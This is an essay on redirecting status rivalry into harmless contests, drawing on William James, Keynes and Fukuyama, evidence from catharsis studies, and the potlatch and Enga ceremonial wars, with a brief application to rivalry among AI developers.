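# Redirecting status competition into harmless contests

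## What does it mean to redirect rivalry instead of removing it?

Channeling is the attempt to move a rivalry from a harmful contest to a harmless one without trying to end the wish to win. Its advocates have proposed sport, science, prizes, business and public service as fields where ambitious people, firms and states might compete with less damage than through conquest or a reckless technological race. Versions of the idea appear in several centuries of political thought. The best-known text is *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), an essay by the American philosopher and psychologist William James.

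The proposal to redirect rivalry depends on what the rivals want. Status is a person's or group's rank in the eyes of others. Prestige is status that others grant freely, out of admiration, whereas a bully's status comes from fear. Unlike getting food or shelter, rising in rank requires someone else to fall. Economists call something a positional good if its value depends on having more of it than others have. First place is the pure case, and a house at the best address or a seat at the most selective university comes close.

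Economic growth cannot make such goods plentiful. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them brings a sense of superiority. Absolute needs have a limit, but relative needs may not, because they rise with the general level of wealth. Keynes forecast that within a century living standards in the progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. In *Imagine There's No Scarcity*, Roberts (2025) puts US output per head, adjusted for inflation, at about $9,000 in 1930 and about $70,000 now, an increase near the top of that range. If every American's income had grown by the same factor, there would be much less hardship, but everyone's income rank would be unchanged.

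A society that fears the effects of the desire for status can give people something harmless to compete for, instead of punishing the desire or trying to educate it away.

### James's substitute for war

James first presented his argument in a talk at Stanford University in 1906. According to Suzuki (2025), the Association for International Conciliation published it as a pamphlet in 1910, and magazines then reprinted it. James was a pacifist, and he wrote largely to explain to other pacifists why they were losing.

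He starts from an oddity in how people feel about past wars. He supposes that hardly any Americans would agree to replace the Civil War in their history with a peaceful settlement, because the memory of sacrifice now belongs to the whole country, yet nobody would vote to start a new civil war to gain a second such memory.

This attachment explains why descriptions of carnage turn so few people against war. James held that modern humans inherit pugnacity and a love of glory from ancestors who lived by raiding, and that for them "the horrors make the fascination." The defenders of war already concede that it is bestial and expensive. They say it is justified because it calls out a courage and devotion that comfortable life leaves idle, and more evidence of its horror and expense does not answer that claim. James thought militarists were reluctant to accept a future that unfolds slowly and without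 drama, and reluctant to give up what they saw as the one setting in which people exert themselves fully. He thought both feelings deserved respect, but the utopias of his day, with their high wages and short hours, satisfied neither.

James therefore argues that people should keep some of what war taught them, including courage, contempt for softness, the surrender of private interest and obedience to command. He calls these martial virtues permanent human goods, even though people first acquired them by fighting, and he thinks a state that lost them would earn contempt and invite attack. This is the least supported part of the essay. James doesn't compare states with more and less martial spirit, and he simply asserts that thousands of years of peace would not breed the fighting disposition out of the species.

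James wrote that patriotic pride and ambition in their military form are "only specifications of a more general competitive passion." They are its first form, and he saw no reason to think they would be its last. People feel proud to belong to a conquering nation; with time and education, they might feel as proud of their country's superiority in something else, and as ashamed of its other failings. On this view, the passion can stay just as strong while its object changes.

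James proposed conscripting all young people for several years into an army that fights nature. Privileged young men would go to coal mines, freight trains, foundries, road gangs, dish-washing and the December fishing fleets, and would come home tougher and with more sympathy for people who do such work all their lives. Fairness was a large part of his argument, because he thought it shameful that accidents of birth give some people nothing but toil and others nothing but ease. He expected the change to take time, skillful propaganda and leaders who seized their chances. He believed that war would continue until somebody organized an equivalent discipline.

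James's essay is only partly a theory of contests, although later discussions of harmless rivalry often borrow its title to describe them. He wanted a substitute for the discipline of war and the civic pride that goes with it. His labor army, whose conscripts would do work such as mining coal, has no opponent except nature, no score and no winner. According to *A Call to Arms?*, a later scholarly article, his question was how a country keeps political unity and civic virtue when no immediate threat galvanizes it.

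James came closer to channeling in *Remarks at the Peace Banquet*, an after-dinner speech from 1904, when he told peace advocates to stop trying to change human nature and to "foster rival excitements, and invent new outlets for heroic energy." But this advice is one item in a longer program, which also calls for peaceable people to take office, editors and statesmen to learn responsibility, and governments to use arbitration on every pretext so that precedents multiply. The one success James cites is Britain's restraint in a quarrel over Venezuela, which he credits to trained responsibility without mentioning any outlet.

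### Two early objections

The London weekly The Spectator discussed the essay in September 1910, shortly after James's death, and found the proposal enticing but unattainable. It complained that James had placed all evil in nature and none in man. It argued that conscripts fighting nature would eventually have to fight other conscripts, because injustice and sincere disagreement over principle would keep causing wars. The reviewer cited the American Civil War as an example, arguing that it had achieved more than a stock of gallant memories because it had convinced the South that slavery was wrong.

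The best reply to this objection is that James's proposal requires only that a hunger for honor make some disputes harder to settle and some wars easier to start. He never held that the love of glory causes every war. He wrote that war-making has definite motives and responds to prudent calculation, and he hoped that reason could settle conflicts of honest interest. A substitute might remove the effect of the hunger for honor, but a quarrel over slavery or territory would still call for courts, bargaining or force. The reply succeeds, but it limits what channeling can do, because even a perfect outlet for status competition would leave most of a rivalry in place if status were only a small part of it.

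The philosopher George Herbert Mead raised a harder difficulty when he returned to William James's essay "The Moral Equivalent of War" in *National-Mindedness and International-Mindedness* (1929). Mead doubted that people enjoy fighting for its own sake, since he thought films and detective stories satisfy the average man's taste for violent adventure. He believed war appeals to people because it makes them feel at one with everybody on their side, and that a common enemy produces this feeling far more readily than a common good does. He suggested testing this by having ten or fifteen acquaintances talk about someone they all admire, then about someone they all dislike, and noticing which conversation is warmer. Mead took James's proposal for labor conscription as an illustration more than a plan, and he did not believe that anyone could create such a cult to order. The journalist Walter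 Lippmann had already remarked in *A Preface to Politics* (1913) that a "moral equivalent" looks pale to practical people beside a policeman's club.

Mead's diagnosis poses a particular problem for contests. A match between two nations can give people the sense of unity they look for in war, but it does so by giving them an opponent. Any dislike of the opponent that comes with this unity may then carry over into politics.

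### Money-making and other outlets

The hope that a safer pursuit might restrain a dangerous passion is much older than James. In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the economist Albert Hirschman traced it through seventeenth- and eighteenth-century writers who defended commerce on political grounds. They argued that a man pursuing profit would be steadier and less violent than one pursuing glory. But an outlet that tames ambition can still do political harm of another kind. Public Books' *B-Sides* essay on the book stresses Hirschman's closing warning that people who come to value comfort and calm above freedom may accept a despot as long as the stock market rises.

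In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that chances to make money draw dangerous human tendencies into fairly harmless channels. Without such chances, the same tendencies may lead to cruelty or the reckless pursuit of power. It is better, he wrote, that a man should "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens," though he acknowledged that wealth is sometimes a means to power over others and only sometimes an alternative to it. He also thought the game of money-making would serve its purpose equally well with much lower stakes once the players were used to them, so his argument does not justify enormous fortunes. Keynes distinguished managing human nature from changing it. An ideal society might teach people to take no interest in the stakes, but he thought a society full of people addicted to money-making does better to let the game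 continue under rules and limits.

In his 1992 book on the end of history, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama used the word megalothymia for the wish to have others acknowledge one as superior. He argued that the long-run health of a liberal democracy depends on how many good outlets it offers for that wish. He listed business first, then electoral politics, and also included science, mountaineering and sport. Ambitious people who spend their lives building companies stay out of the army and do not try to seize the state. Fukuyama thought football's World Cup had replaced military competition as the chief outlet for national striving in most of Europe.

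Fukuyama worried, however, that symbolic victories might not satisfy everyone for good. He pointed to the crowds that cheered for war in European capitals in 1914, after a century without a continent-wide conflict, and interpreted their enthusiasm as a revolt against safe and prosperous middle-class life. Those crowds already had commerce, science and organized sport as outlets, so if he read their mood correctly, having plenty of outlets did not prevent the war. He still holds to the underlying psychology, and in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, a 2026 conversation with Mounk, he discusses why the struggle for recognition drives history more than material interest does.

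### Four mechanisms and the evidence each would need

James, Keynes and Fukuyama recommend similar things for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different predictions. Their arguments involve at least four mechanisms.

A harmless contest might use up the motive for rivalry. Fukuyama compares outlets to a grounding wire that carries off surplus energy. The comparison depends on what psychologists have called a drive-discharge model, in which aggression builds up until some activity drains it. If the model is correct, people who have just competed should be less combative than similar people who have not, and the effect should wear off as aggression builds up again. Experimenters can test this fairly directly by randomly assigning volunteers to compete or do something else.

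A contest might instead take time, money and attention away from the dangerous rivalry, even if the desire to win stays just as strong. A founder who spends every evening on a company has no evenings left to plot a coup, even if he would like to. Evidence of this effect has to show that budgets, staff or working hours moved out of the dangerous activity. If a government funds its Olympic team by cutting the museum budget, for example, the team has not taken money from the army.

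Winning may also give competitors the standing they wanted, but only if the people whose respect they seek value the contest. A general who craves the respect of other generals gains little from a chess title. A researcher would need to show that the relevant audience honors the victory and that the winner then competes less hard elsewhere. The main difficulty is the losers, since a single ranking leaves most entrants with no more standing than they had before. One answer is to create many rankings so that more people can place high in at least one.

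Over a longer period, a contest might change what people admire. James was counting on this when he imagined a morality of civic honor growing up on the ruins of military honor. So was Keynes in 1930, when he predicted that once growth had solved the economic problem, most people would feel no obligation to applaud the pursuit of wealth and would consider the love of money as a possession close to a mental illness. The United States has more or less had that growth, but people there still seem to admire great fortunes. Good evidence for such a change would be a long record of whom people honor and which careers they choose, along with a fall in the dangerous conduct that began only after the shift in admiration.

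Whichever mechanism an advocate has in mind, redirection works only if the dangerous rivalry ends up smaller than it would have been without the contest. A contest can be popular and well run without having that effect. Suppose two hostile states begin an annual chess match and five years later cut their arsenals. The match may have helped, but a thaw between the governments could have produced both the match and the cuts, or one state may have run out of money. James's banquet program would raise the same problem if a government carried it out in full, because arbitration and new outlets would arrive together and either could have produced any peace that followed. Researchers could compare pairs of rivals that had such a contest with similar pairs that did not, or look for contests that began for reasons unrelated to the state of the rivalry. Failing those, records of what leaders planned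 to do with the same money and effort would be useful. The comparison also has to allow for the possibility that the contest made the quarrel worse by adding a new grievance.

In artificial intelligence, the main competitors are the frontier developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable models, and the governments of the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot, compete for customers and capital. They also compete for first place on public tests of ability, credit for scientific discoveries, the esteem of researchers they hope to hire and, in some cases, a reputation as the responsible company. For the two governments, leadership in AI is a source of military and economic strength, but it is also a mark of national greatness and an advertisement for their political systems. Redirecting rivalry could affect only the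 competition for status, which is hard to separate from the rest because a model at the top of the rankings also attracts customers, and the abilities that put it there may have military uses.

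## Does competing in a harmless arena make people less aggressive?

Researchers have tested the drive-discharge model, in which a contest drains off aggression, far more than the other mechanisms. This release is usually called catharsis. The model owes much to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, who treated aggression as an instinct that presses for satisfaction. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who drew heavily on Freud, applied it to sport in *On Aggression* (1966). In Scientific American's *Battle fatigue*, John Horgan quotes Lorenz's view that the main function of modern sport is "the cathartic discharge of the aggressive urge," and that the Olympics do the same for nations' militant enthusiasm.

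Belief in the model has persisted despite a good deal of contrary evidence. In 1988 the American sociologist Robert Nisbet wrote that football, hockey and boxing relieve pressures whose only outlets had once been wars, madhouses and public hangings (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Nisbet on how violent, contact sports like football redirect people's energies away*). Wann, Carlson and colleagues (1999) noted in *Beliefs in symbolic catharsis* that much of the public still believed in catharsis although earlier studies had consistently refuted it.

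According to the culture-pattern model, people who grow up where fighting brings honor learn to fight, partly through their games. The anthropologist Paul Heelas (1983), in *Anthropological Perspectives on Violence*, calls this process enforcement, in which a culture encourages displays of aggression and the displays often make people more aggressive.

The two models lead to different predictions that researchers can test. If rough sport and war both drain aggression, societies with plenty of rough sport should fight fewer wars than societies without it, and interest in rough sport should drop during a war because people already have an outlet. If people learn aggression as a pattern, rough sport and war should be common in the same societies and increase in the same years.

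### Sipes's twenty societies

The anthropologist Richard Sipes tested both predictions in *War, Sports and Aggression* (1973). He picked ten warlike societies and ten peaceful ones from the ethnographic record, then looked for combative sports in each. Garry Chick and John Loy, whom Goh quotes, define combative sports as those in which opponents may make contact and try to inflict real or symbolic injury or gain ground on the field, along with games that plainly imitate war. This definition includes wrestling and American football but not running races.

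| | Combative sports | No combative sports |
|---|---|---|
| Ten warlike societies | 9 | 1 |
| Ten peaceful societies | 2 | 8 |

The phi coefficient, the usual measure of association for such a table, is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Here it is (9 × 8 − 1 × 2) / √(10 × 10 × 11 × 9), or about 0.70. If war and combative sports were unrelated, chance would produce a table at least this lopsided in the same direction about three times in a thousand.

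To test the prediction about timing, Sipes followed the United States through years of war and peace. According to Scientific American, he reported that boxing, hockey and football gain popularity when a country is at war and lose it in peacetime. This evidence is weaker, because one country has only a handful of wars and each war changes many things at once. In the First World War, for example, the American military used football for recreation and physical training, and many people followed the matches between camps. That would have made the sport more popular whether or not Americans had become more aggressive.

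The sample of twenty societies is also very small. If Sipes had misjudged one warlike society that played combative sports and one peaceful society that did not, the table's counts would be 8, 2, 3 and 7. Phi would fall to 0.50, and the probability of getting such a result by chance would rise to about 3.5 percent. Peaceful societies are so scarce that he had trouble finding any, so his ten can hardly represent a large population.

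Defenders of Lorenz could argue, more persuasively than by citing the sample size, that some societies generate more aggression than others and express it in both war and sport. Sport could then still drain some of that aggression, and the Aztecs, one of Sipes's warlike cases, might have fought even more without their rough games. A comparison of societies at one moment can't rule this out. The comparison does count against the stronger claim that a people with a vigorous sporting outlet will have little appetite for war, since nine of the ten warlike societies had such an outlet.

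### Which comes first, the war or the game?

Chick, Loy and Andrew Miracle reappraised catharsis in *Combative Sport and Warfare* (1997), along with what they called spillover, the idea that violence in one part of a culture spreads to others. Deaner and Smith, who later compared sports in fifty societies, cite the 1997 paper for the finding that combative games are associated with more frequent homicide, and cite it alongside Sipes for the link with war. The homicide finding gives no support to the narrower claim that rough games reduce violence between neighbors even if they don't reduce war.

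None of this shows that games cause wars. In *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, Carol and Melvin Ember (2004) suggest that the influence runs mostly from war to games. They had coders rate homicide and assault in a worldwide sample that began with 186 mostly preindustrial societies. Both were more common in societies that often went to war, but this link largely disappeared once the Embers controlled for how hard parents trained their sons to be aggressive. On this reading, parents who need brave warriors raise aggressive boys, some of whom later hurt people in their own society. The Embers cite Sipes and Chick's group for the finding that warlike sports tend to occur alongside war and other violence.

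The Embers tested whether war leads societies to train boys for aggression, or the reverse, by looking at societies that outside powers, usually colonial ones, had forced to stop fighting. These societies trained boys for aggression less than societies still at war. Those that had been at peace longer also did so less than those that had stopped fighting more recently, as one would expect if parents gradually lose a reason to raise fighters. Both differences are modest. The Embers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of about 0.04. The more common two-tailed test would have put both above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

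If the Embers are right, combative sport is mostly a symptom of war, so adding it would not calm a society and banning it might not either. They also found that fear of unpredictable food shortages was the best predictor of frequent war, and found little or no support for the theory that frustration leads to war. The link to food shortages is another problem for Lorenz's theory, because an outlet for pent-up feeling cannot do much about wars over food.

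Michelle Scalise Sugiyama and colleagues (2018) listed eight types of movement that hunter-gatherers regularly used in lethal raids, then searched the records of 100 clusters of related cultures for contact games played in teams. All 46 clusters with usable descriptions had games with at least one of the movements, and 39 had games with four or more. Humans also seem to be the only species that play-fights in teams, according to *Toward a Natural History of Team Sports* (Kniffin and Scalise Sugiyama, 2018). A press account, *Researchers analyze how competitive team sports shaped the physical and psychological skills* (2018), adds that such games let men judge how committed their teammates are and how they perform under pressure, which is useful to know before a raid.

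The evidence suggests that team contact games could serve as practice for war, but it does not show that they did. The ethnographers did not record play systematically, the study did not compare how often players and non-players went raiding, and men might use the same movements in hunting. Still, the finding fits badly with the hope that a game that teaches men to fight as a group makes them less able or less willing to do so.

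### A limited case for catharsis

Heelas accepts that culture can teach aggression, but he thinks the critics of catharsis go too far. He rejects Lorenz's strong version of the theory because anger fades with time, even without an outlet. In his more limited version, an angry person who finds a release may lose some of the incentive to attack, as long as the activity doesn't glorify attacking.

Heelas expects a display of aggression to release it when the display contrasts with ordinary life, and to strengthen it when the display repeats what the culture already praises. The Utku, an Inuit people, strongly disapprove of anger toward one another, yet they beat their dogs harder than discipline could require. This is hard to explain if people learn aggression from their culture, and Heelas takes the beatings as a release. He thinks Balinese cockfights both release and strengthen aggression,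 since they let men vent anger while celebrating aggressive values.

The Utku case shows that a peaceful people can have a violent practice. It doesn't show that they would fight each other without the practice, because nobody observed them without it. But the difference between having a violent practice and needing it as an outlet helps explain why the same pastime can look like a substitute for war in one country and an extension of it in another. Horgan describes Airsoft, a war game played with replica guns that fire plastic pellets. It began in Japan, which has a pacifist constitution and strict gun laws, and some players think Japanese men enjoy it because real soldiering is closed to them. Many of the Americans Horgan played with were soldiers or veterans, so they had already had real soldiering as an outlet.

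By Heelas's test, major-league American sport is unlikely to be cathartic. In *The Militarization of U.S. Sports*, Sirvent (2025) describes military flyovers before football games and camouflage team uniforms, and argues that they glorify war while hiding how deadly it is. Leagues profit from praising the armed forces, which benefit in turn from the emotion of the games.

### What angry people do afterward

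Experiments can test catharsis more directly than anthropology can. In the standard design, which Heelas describes, someone annoys the volunteers, they retaliate, and they then get a second chance to hurt the same person. If catharsis works, they should be gentler the second time. Some experiments found this, but the volunteers may have held back because they felt guilty about retaliating. When one team designed an experiment to minimize such restraint, the volunteers became more aggressive.

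*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) is the largest recent synthesis. It pools 154 studies with 10,189 participants and separates activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, from those that excite it, such as running and hitting a punching bag. It measures effects with Hedges's g, the difference between the treated and untreated groups in standard deviations. A negative value means the treated group showed less anger, hostility or aggression.

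| Activity | Hedges's g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming activities, all | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 | 299 |
| Arousing activities, all | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 | 146 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 7 |
| Physical education classes | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.12 | 13 |
| Martial arts | −0.006 | −0.08 to 0.07 | 26 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 | 7 |
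| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 | 17 |

Calming activities helped moderately, with an estimate of −0.55 for anger alone. Arousing activities had an average effect close to zero, although the effects in individual studies ranged from large reductions to large increases.

If the discharge model is right that aggressive acts drain aggression, kickboxing should reduce aggression more than cycling does. Kjærvik and Bushman found almost no difference between aggressive activities (an effect size of −0.03) and other activities (−0.05). Martial arts, the closest activity in the data to a combative sport, had no measurable effect on average.

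Ball sports and physical education classes are the exception. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that this is because both involve play, which puts people in a good mood. That explanation doesn't assume that people have built-up aggression to release, and it fits their finding that arousing activities reduced anger when people did them in groups but not when they did them alone. However, the ball-sports figure is based on only seven effects and could easily change, and Kjærvik and Bushman urge caution about such small numbers. They also did not separate winners from losers, which would matter a great deal for a theory about status.

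Most participants behind the calming result had not been provoked before the researchers measured them. Among those who had, the estimate shrank to −0.22, with an interval that just reached zero. So the studies are better evidence about lowering everyday irritability than about calming someone with a fresh grievance.

### Outlets that need no discharge

Contests could reduce violence by training people in self-control, even if nobody has stored-up aggression to release. The sociologist Norbert Elias, who wrote *Quest for Excitement* (1986) with Eric Dunning, saw sport this way. In medieval folk football, whole villages could fight over a ball with few rules and many injuries. Over several centuries, English players and clubs fixed the number of players, limited the force allowed and appointed referees. Fox hunters came to leave the killing to their hounds and enjoy the chase. Elias thought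 modern sport lets people feel the excitement of a battle while controlling themselves, and he saw its rise as part of a wider growth of restraint in societies where the state had taken control of violence.

Lorenz's account predicts a release that works at once and wears off, whereas Elias's predicts a habit of restraint that grows with years of practice and persists between matches. Elias's account also makes the referee more important than the exertion. One finding in the meta-analysis weakly supports him: arousing activities reduced anger more when they ran for more sessions. But regular exercise has many other effects that could explain this. Elias's history, like the anthropology, also leaves the order of cause and effect unclear, since strong states may have pacified their subjects first and gentler games may have followed. Elias also recognized that no authority holds a monopoly of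 force between states, so people who have learned to obey a referee at home may still go to war abroad.

Outlets may also work by taking up people's time. The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna tested this in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009) by comparing weekends when American cinemas showed very violent films with weekends when they showed few. For every million people who watched a violent film on a given day, violent crime that evening fell by 1.1 to 1.3 percent. Crime stayed lower after midnight, when the films had ended, and Dahl and DellaVigna thought this was because cinemagoers had drunk less. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, and found no rebound over the next three weeks.

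Dahl and DellaVigna interpreted the drop in crime as an effect of where young men spent their evening, not as catharsis. The violent films reduced crime because they attracted people who were likely to commit it and kept them in the cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna also found indirect signs that violent content makes viewers somewhat more aggressive, as laboratory studies had suggested.

Televised sport seems to work the same way. Copus and Laqueur (2019), in *Entertainment as crime prevention*, compared crime reports in Chicago on Monday nights when the Bears were playing with reports on other Mondays, because the football schedule should be unrelated to crime. Reports were about 15 percent lower during the games. During the Super Bowl they fell by about a quarter, but reports of violent crime rose just after it ended. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that watching football reduces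 aggression.

These are the strongest causal studies of any outlet discussed so far, and they support the narrow claim that a diversion works while it occupies the people who would otherwise do harm. Governments are harder to occupy than young men because they can hire separate staffs for sport and for missiles.

### From angry people to rival organizations

The anger studies give no reason to expect that a general or a chief executive who has just competed hard at something harmless will have less drive to compete at something dangerous. Anyone who proposes a contest because they expect this effect is relying on a mechanism that has failed most of its tests.

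They are much weaker evidence about whether contests can reduce a rivalry between organizations, because such rivalries don't depend on anger. A defense ministry can plan an arms buildup calmly, and the plans can stay in force after everyone who drew them up has retired. Even war is only loosely linked to personal aggression. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein (2001) argues that societies have to work hard to get men to fight, which would hardly be necessary if war came from natural fury. He also points out that peaceful societies can become warlike and warlike ones peaceful, as the !Kung of southern Africa did, which an inborn drive can't easily explain.

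A person can want to come first without being angry at anybody, and the experiments rarely measure this wish for rank. Participants in the anger studies mostly filled in questionnaires about their own feelings, and the researchers did not ask whose respect they wanted or whether they had gained it. A null result for punching bags therefore doesn't show whether a prize or a championship could give a competitor enough standing to stop seeking it elsewhere. Sipes's table doesn't show this either, since it covers only combative sports, not chess, poetry or science.

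The anger studies also don't measure loyalty. For *The evolutionary significance of Red Sox Nation*, Winegard and Deaner (2010) surveyed 495 undergraduates and found that keener sports fans put more weight on group loyalty, with a correlation of 0.27. Concern about harm and fairness was unrelated to how much they followed sport. The correlation is modest and may mean only that loyal people become fans. But if a contest does strengthen loyalty, its players and spectators could go home in a better mood and more willing to back their own side in a real dispute, and a questionnaire about anger would measure only the change in mood.

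## Have societies ever replaced fighting with contests?

Sipes looked at each society at only one point in time, so his table can't show what happens when a society that fights wars takes up a contest. Anthropologists have described several peoples in Canada and Papua New Guinea who made this change. In most of these cases, a colonial government was suppressing war at the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect the contest itself had.

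### Wars of property

The Kwakwaka'wakw, whom older books call the Kwakiutl, live on northern Vancouver Island and the nearby coast of British Columbia. At a potlatch, a high-ranking host holds a feast, claims a name or privilege, and gives property to the guests, who act as witnesses to the claim. Rivals who don't then match or exceed the gifts lose standing.

In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the anthropologist Helen Codere argued that this competition replaced war. The Kwakwaka'wakw contrasted "wars of property" with "wars with blood," and Codere thought the phrases recorded a real historical change. Hummel wrote in a review of the book that she supplemented ethnographers' accounts with dated reports by early travelers and government officials. ABC BookWorld, a reference site on British Columbia's authors, dates her potlatch period from 1849 to 1921.

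In the decades after the Hudson's Bay Company opened a trading fort in Kwakwaka'wakw territory in 1849, British warships punished raids, which made fighting more dangerous. Smallpox and other diseases killed much of the population, leaving fewer warriors and many noble titles without an obvious heir, so more people had a reason to claim a title by holding a potlatch. Trade and wages also paid for far larger gifts. Together, these changes could have produced more potlatches and fewer wars even if nobody had ever given a feast instead of launching a raid.

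The phrases about property and blood are good evidence that hosts thought of giving as a kind of combat. But people might have started talking this way after the warships had made real combat too risky.

*It Is a Strict Law That Bids Us Dance* (Masco, 1995) lists Codere's thesis among many competing interpretations of the potlatch, including an investment that earns interest, a way of distributing food and a religious event. Masco argues that all of them underestimate the effect of European colonization, and studies how Kwakwaka'wakw beliefs changed under it. If Masco is right, colonization was changing both the potlatch and the rivalry, so the potlatches Codere studied were not simply an old custom that absorbed an old rivalry.

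Canada's ban on the potlatch is a rough test of whether the potlatch prevented war. Hopkins's *Outlawed Social Life* dates the ban from 1885 to 1951. Officials enforced it unevenly until they prosecuted guests at a large potlatch in 1921, after which people held potlatches in secret or on a smaller scale. If the potlatch had been preventing war, suppressing it should have made war more likely, but the wars did not return. By the 1920s, then, the Canadian state could keep the peace without the potlatch. Gift-giving may have mattered more in the 1850s, when the state was weak.

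### The Great Ceremonial Wars

The Enga of the Papua New Guinea highlands are a more useful case because they began to limit their wars before any colonial police arrived. Gold prospectors passed through around 1934. The Australian administration opened a post at Wabag, in central Enga, in 1939 and extended its control to the rest of the region only after the Second World War. *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu, 2024) reconstructs the earlier period from the oral histories of 110 tribes, each made up of several clans.

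The sweet potato reached the Enga some 350 to 450 years ago and let them raise many more pigs. As people moved to the best land, they fought large wars over it. Afterward, allies quarreled over the gains, young men were eager to keep fighting, and trade routes were broken. By about the mid-1800s, tribes in central Enga had developed tournaments that Wiessner and colleagues call the Great Ceremonial Wars. These tournaments kept the parts of a big war that people valued, including the display of strength and the exchanges with allies that followed, but removed most of the killing.

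Four pairs of opponents held these tournaments, and each pair met every eight to twenty years. Each side lodged with host clans, which fed the warriors for weeks or months and supplied some fighters. The two sides fought on an agreed field, so neither could win land, and the rules forbade ambushes and raids. The rules also forbade killing the *watenge*, the leaders who organized the event, although an opponent who captured one could pluck the plumes from his headdress. Women, who normally kept apart from men during a war, cheered from the sidelines by day and courted the warriors at night. When the leaders agreed to stop, the warriors threw their weapons into the river, and some young men cried on the way home because the fun was over.

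Over the next two to four years, each side repaid its hosts with pigs, game and valuables. After the last Great War, more than twenty clans killed between 1,000 and 2,000 pigs in one day. An elder who had seen the last two episodes said people had "planned and planted" the wars like a garden for the sake of these exchanges. Opponents could not exchange with each other, so the new friendships and marriages joined each side to its hosts and allies, not to its enemy.

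Recent episodes of the Great Wars killed four or five men each, and their relatives did not avenge them. Ordinary wars before colonial rule caused an average of 3.7 deaths, according to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012). But an ordinary war usually set one clan of several hundred people and its allies against another, whereas a Great War occupied most of the able-bodied men of whole tribes for months. The risk to each fighter was probably much lower in a Great War.

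It is harder to show that the tournaments reduced ordinary war. Clans within a participating tribe had to stop fighting one another before a Great War could begin, which must have brought some peace. But the episodes were years apart, and ordinary wars continued. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt found that, of 64 enemy deaths he recorded in wars between about 1900 and 1955, the killers' clans had paid compensation for 45.

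Those payments may also explain the restraint. The Enga had long compensated allies for men lost in battle, but they began to compensate enemies only around 1850, roughly when the Great Wars were developing. A clan could now owe many pigs for each killing. To limit these payments, clans adopted rules against harming women and children, finishing off the wounded and burning women's houses. The payments might have made wars less destructive even without the tournaments.

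Nobody counted ordinary wars before and after the Great Wars began. The elders' accounts mostly describe the last few episodes, and Wiessner and colleagues suspect that the early Great Wars were less orderly. So the Enga clearly created a safer form of war, but it is uncertain whether it replaced many dangerous wars.

### From tournaments to pigs

The Great Wars were later replaced by a contest without battles. In eastern Enga, people who wanted to control trade had developed the Tee cycle, a system of exchange through long chains of partners. Families first sent small gifts such as piglets, salt and shells along the chain. Live pigs then came back, and each clan handed them on at a public festival. The people who had received pigs slaughtered about half of them and sent the pork back toward the givers. A family gained prestige by giving away a great deal of wealth, and people counted what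 each family gave, not the clan's total. War would have blocked the pigs, so clans along the route had to stop fighting.

Leaders whose clans belonged to both systems used pigs from the Tee to pay for the Great Wars and sent pigs from the Great War exchanges back into the Tee. As the tournaments grew, they took more time and wealth. Leaders realized that the Tee would let them manage more wealth at less cost, and the clans gradually switched to it. Three of the four Great Wars had ended before the first Europeans arrived, and the last was fought in the late 1930s or early 1940s. Many participants loved the excitement and gave up the wars only once they were convinced that the Tee would bring them the same benefits.

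This is the best evidence in these cases that competitors will leave a violent contest for a less violent one without being forced by police. They could switch without first losing their aggression, contrary to what the drive-discharge model would suggest. The Tee offered leaders the same kind of prestige, before much the same audience, with smaller overall losses. Wiessner and colleagues treat time and pigs as a larger part of those losses than lives.

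The switch was probably easier because exchange was already one purpose of the fighting. *From spears to M-16s* (2006) argues that wars in simple societies are largely acts of retaliation that restore a balance of power, so that trade and marriage between groups can continue. A group that fights for something its rivals would never trade, such as sole control of a territory, would have less reason to accept a substitute like the Tee.

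The Tee also became dangerous as it grew. When Europeans arrived, it linked more than 200 clans, and by the early 1950s scores of leaders were trying to set its timetable. Some used deceit and murder, or started tribal fights to block a rival's cycle. At one meeting, a leader named Lambu threw leaves at his greatest rival, Peke, and told him to close his eyes forever. Peke, humiliated in front of the crowd, took revenge by damaging a sacred site of Lambu's tribe. Some months later a man shot Peke, supposedly by mistake.

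The last large Tee cycle took place in 1978 and 1979. By then, young people could gain more wealth and influence through government or business.

### War returns with new weapons

Armed Australian patrols kept the peace in Enga from the 1950s, but warfare returned a few years before Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. The Tee exchange network was still running then and did not prevent the new wars. The fighting was limited at first. Wiessner told the University of Utah that she used to carry her lunch up a hill to watch a battle, which was "almost like a football game."

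In 1990 young men began to use shotguns and semiautomatic rifles. Ambushes replaced pitched battles, and clans hired gunmen. Between 1991 and 2010 about 500 wars killed 4,816 people, with an average of 19 deaths per war in the first five years. When an elder tried to settle one dispute in the old way, young men with high-powered weapons told him that his day had come and gone.

Earlier generations of Enga rejected guns in warfare to avoid carnage. That restraint depended on fighters caring about their elders' approval. Once young men could gain a reputation among other gunmen, the elders had little to offer them.

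### Football under a ban on war

In the Eastern Highlands, the ban on war came before football. Australian patrol officers, known as kiaps, brought the villages there under control from the late 1940s and imprisoned men who kept fighting. They also handed out footballs, hoping the game would help former warriors release their aggression.

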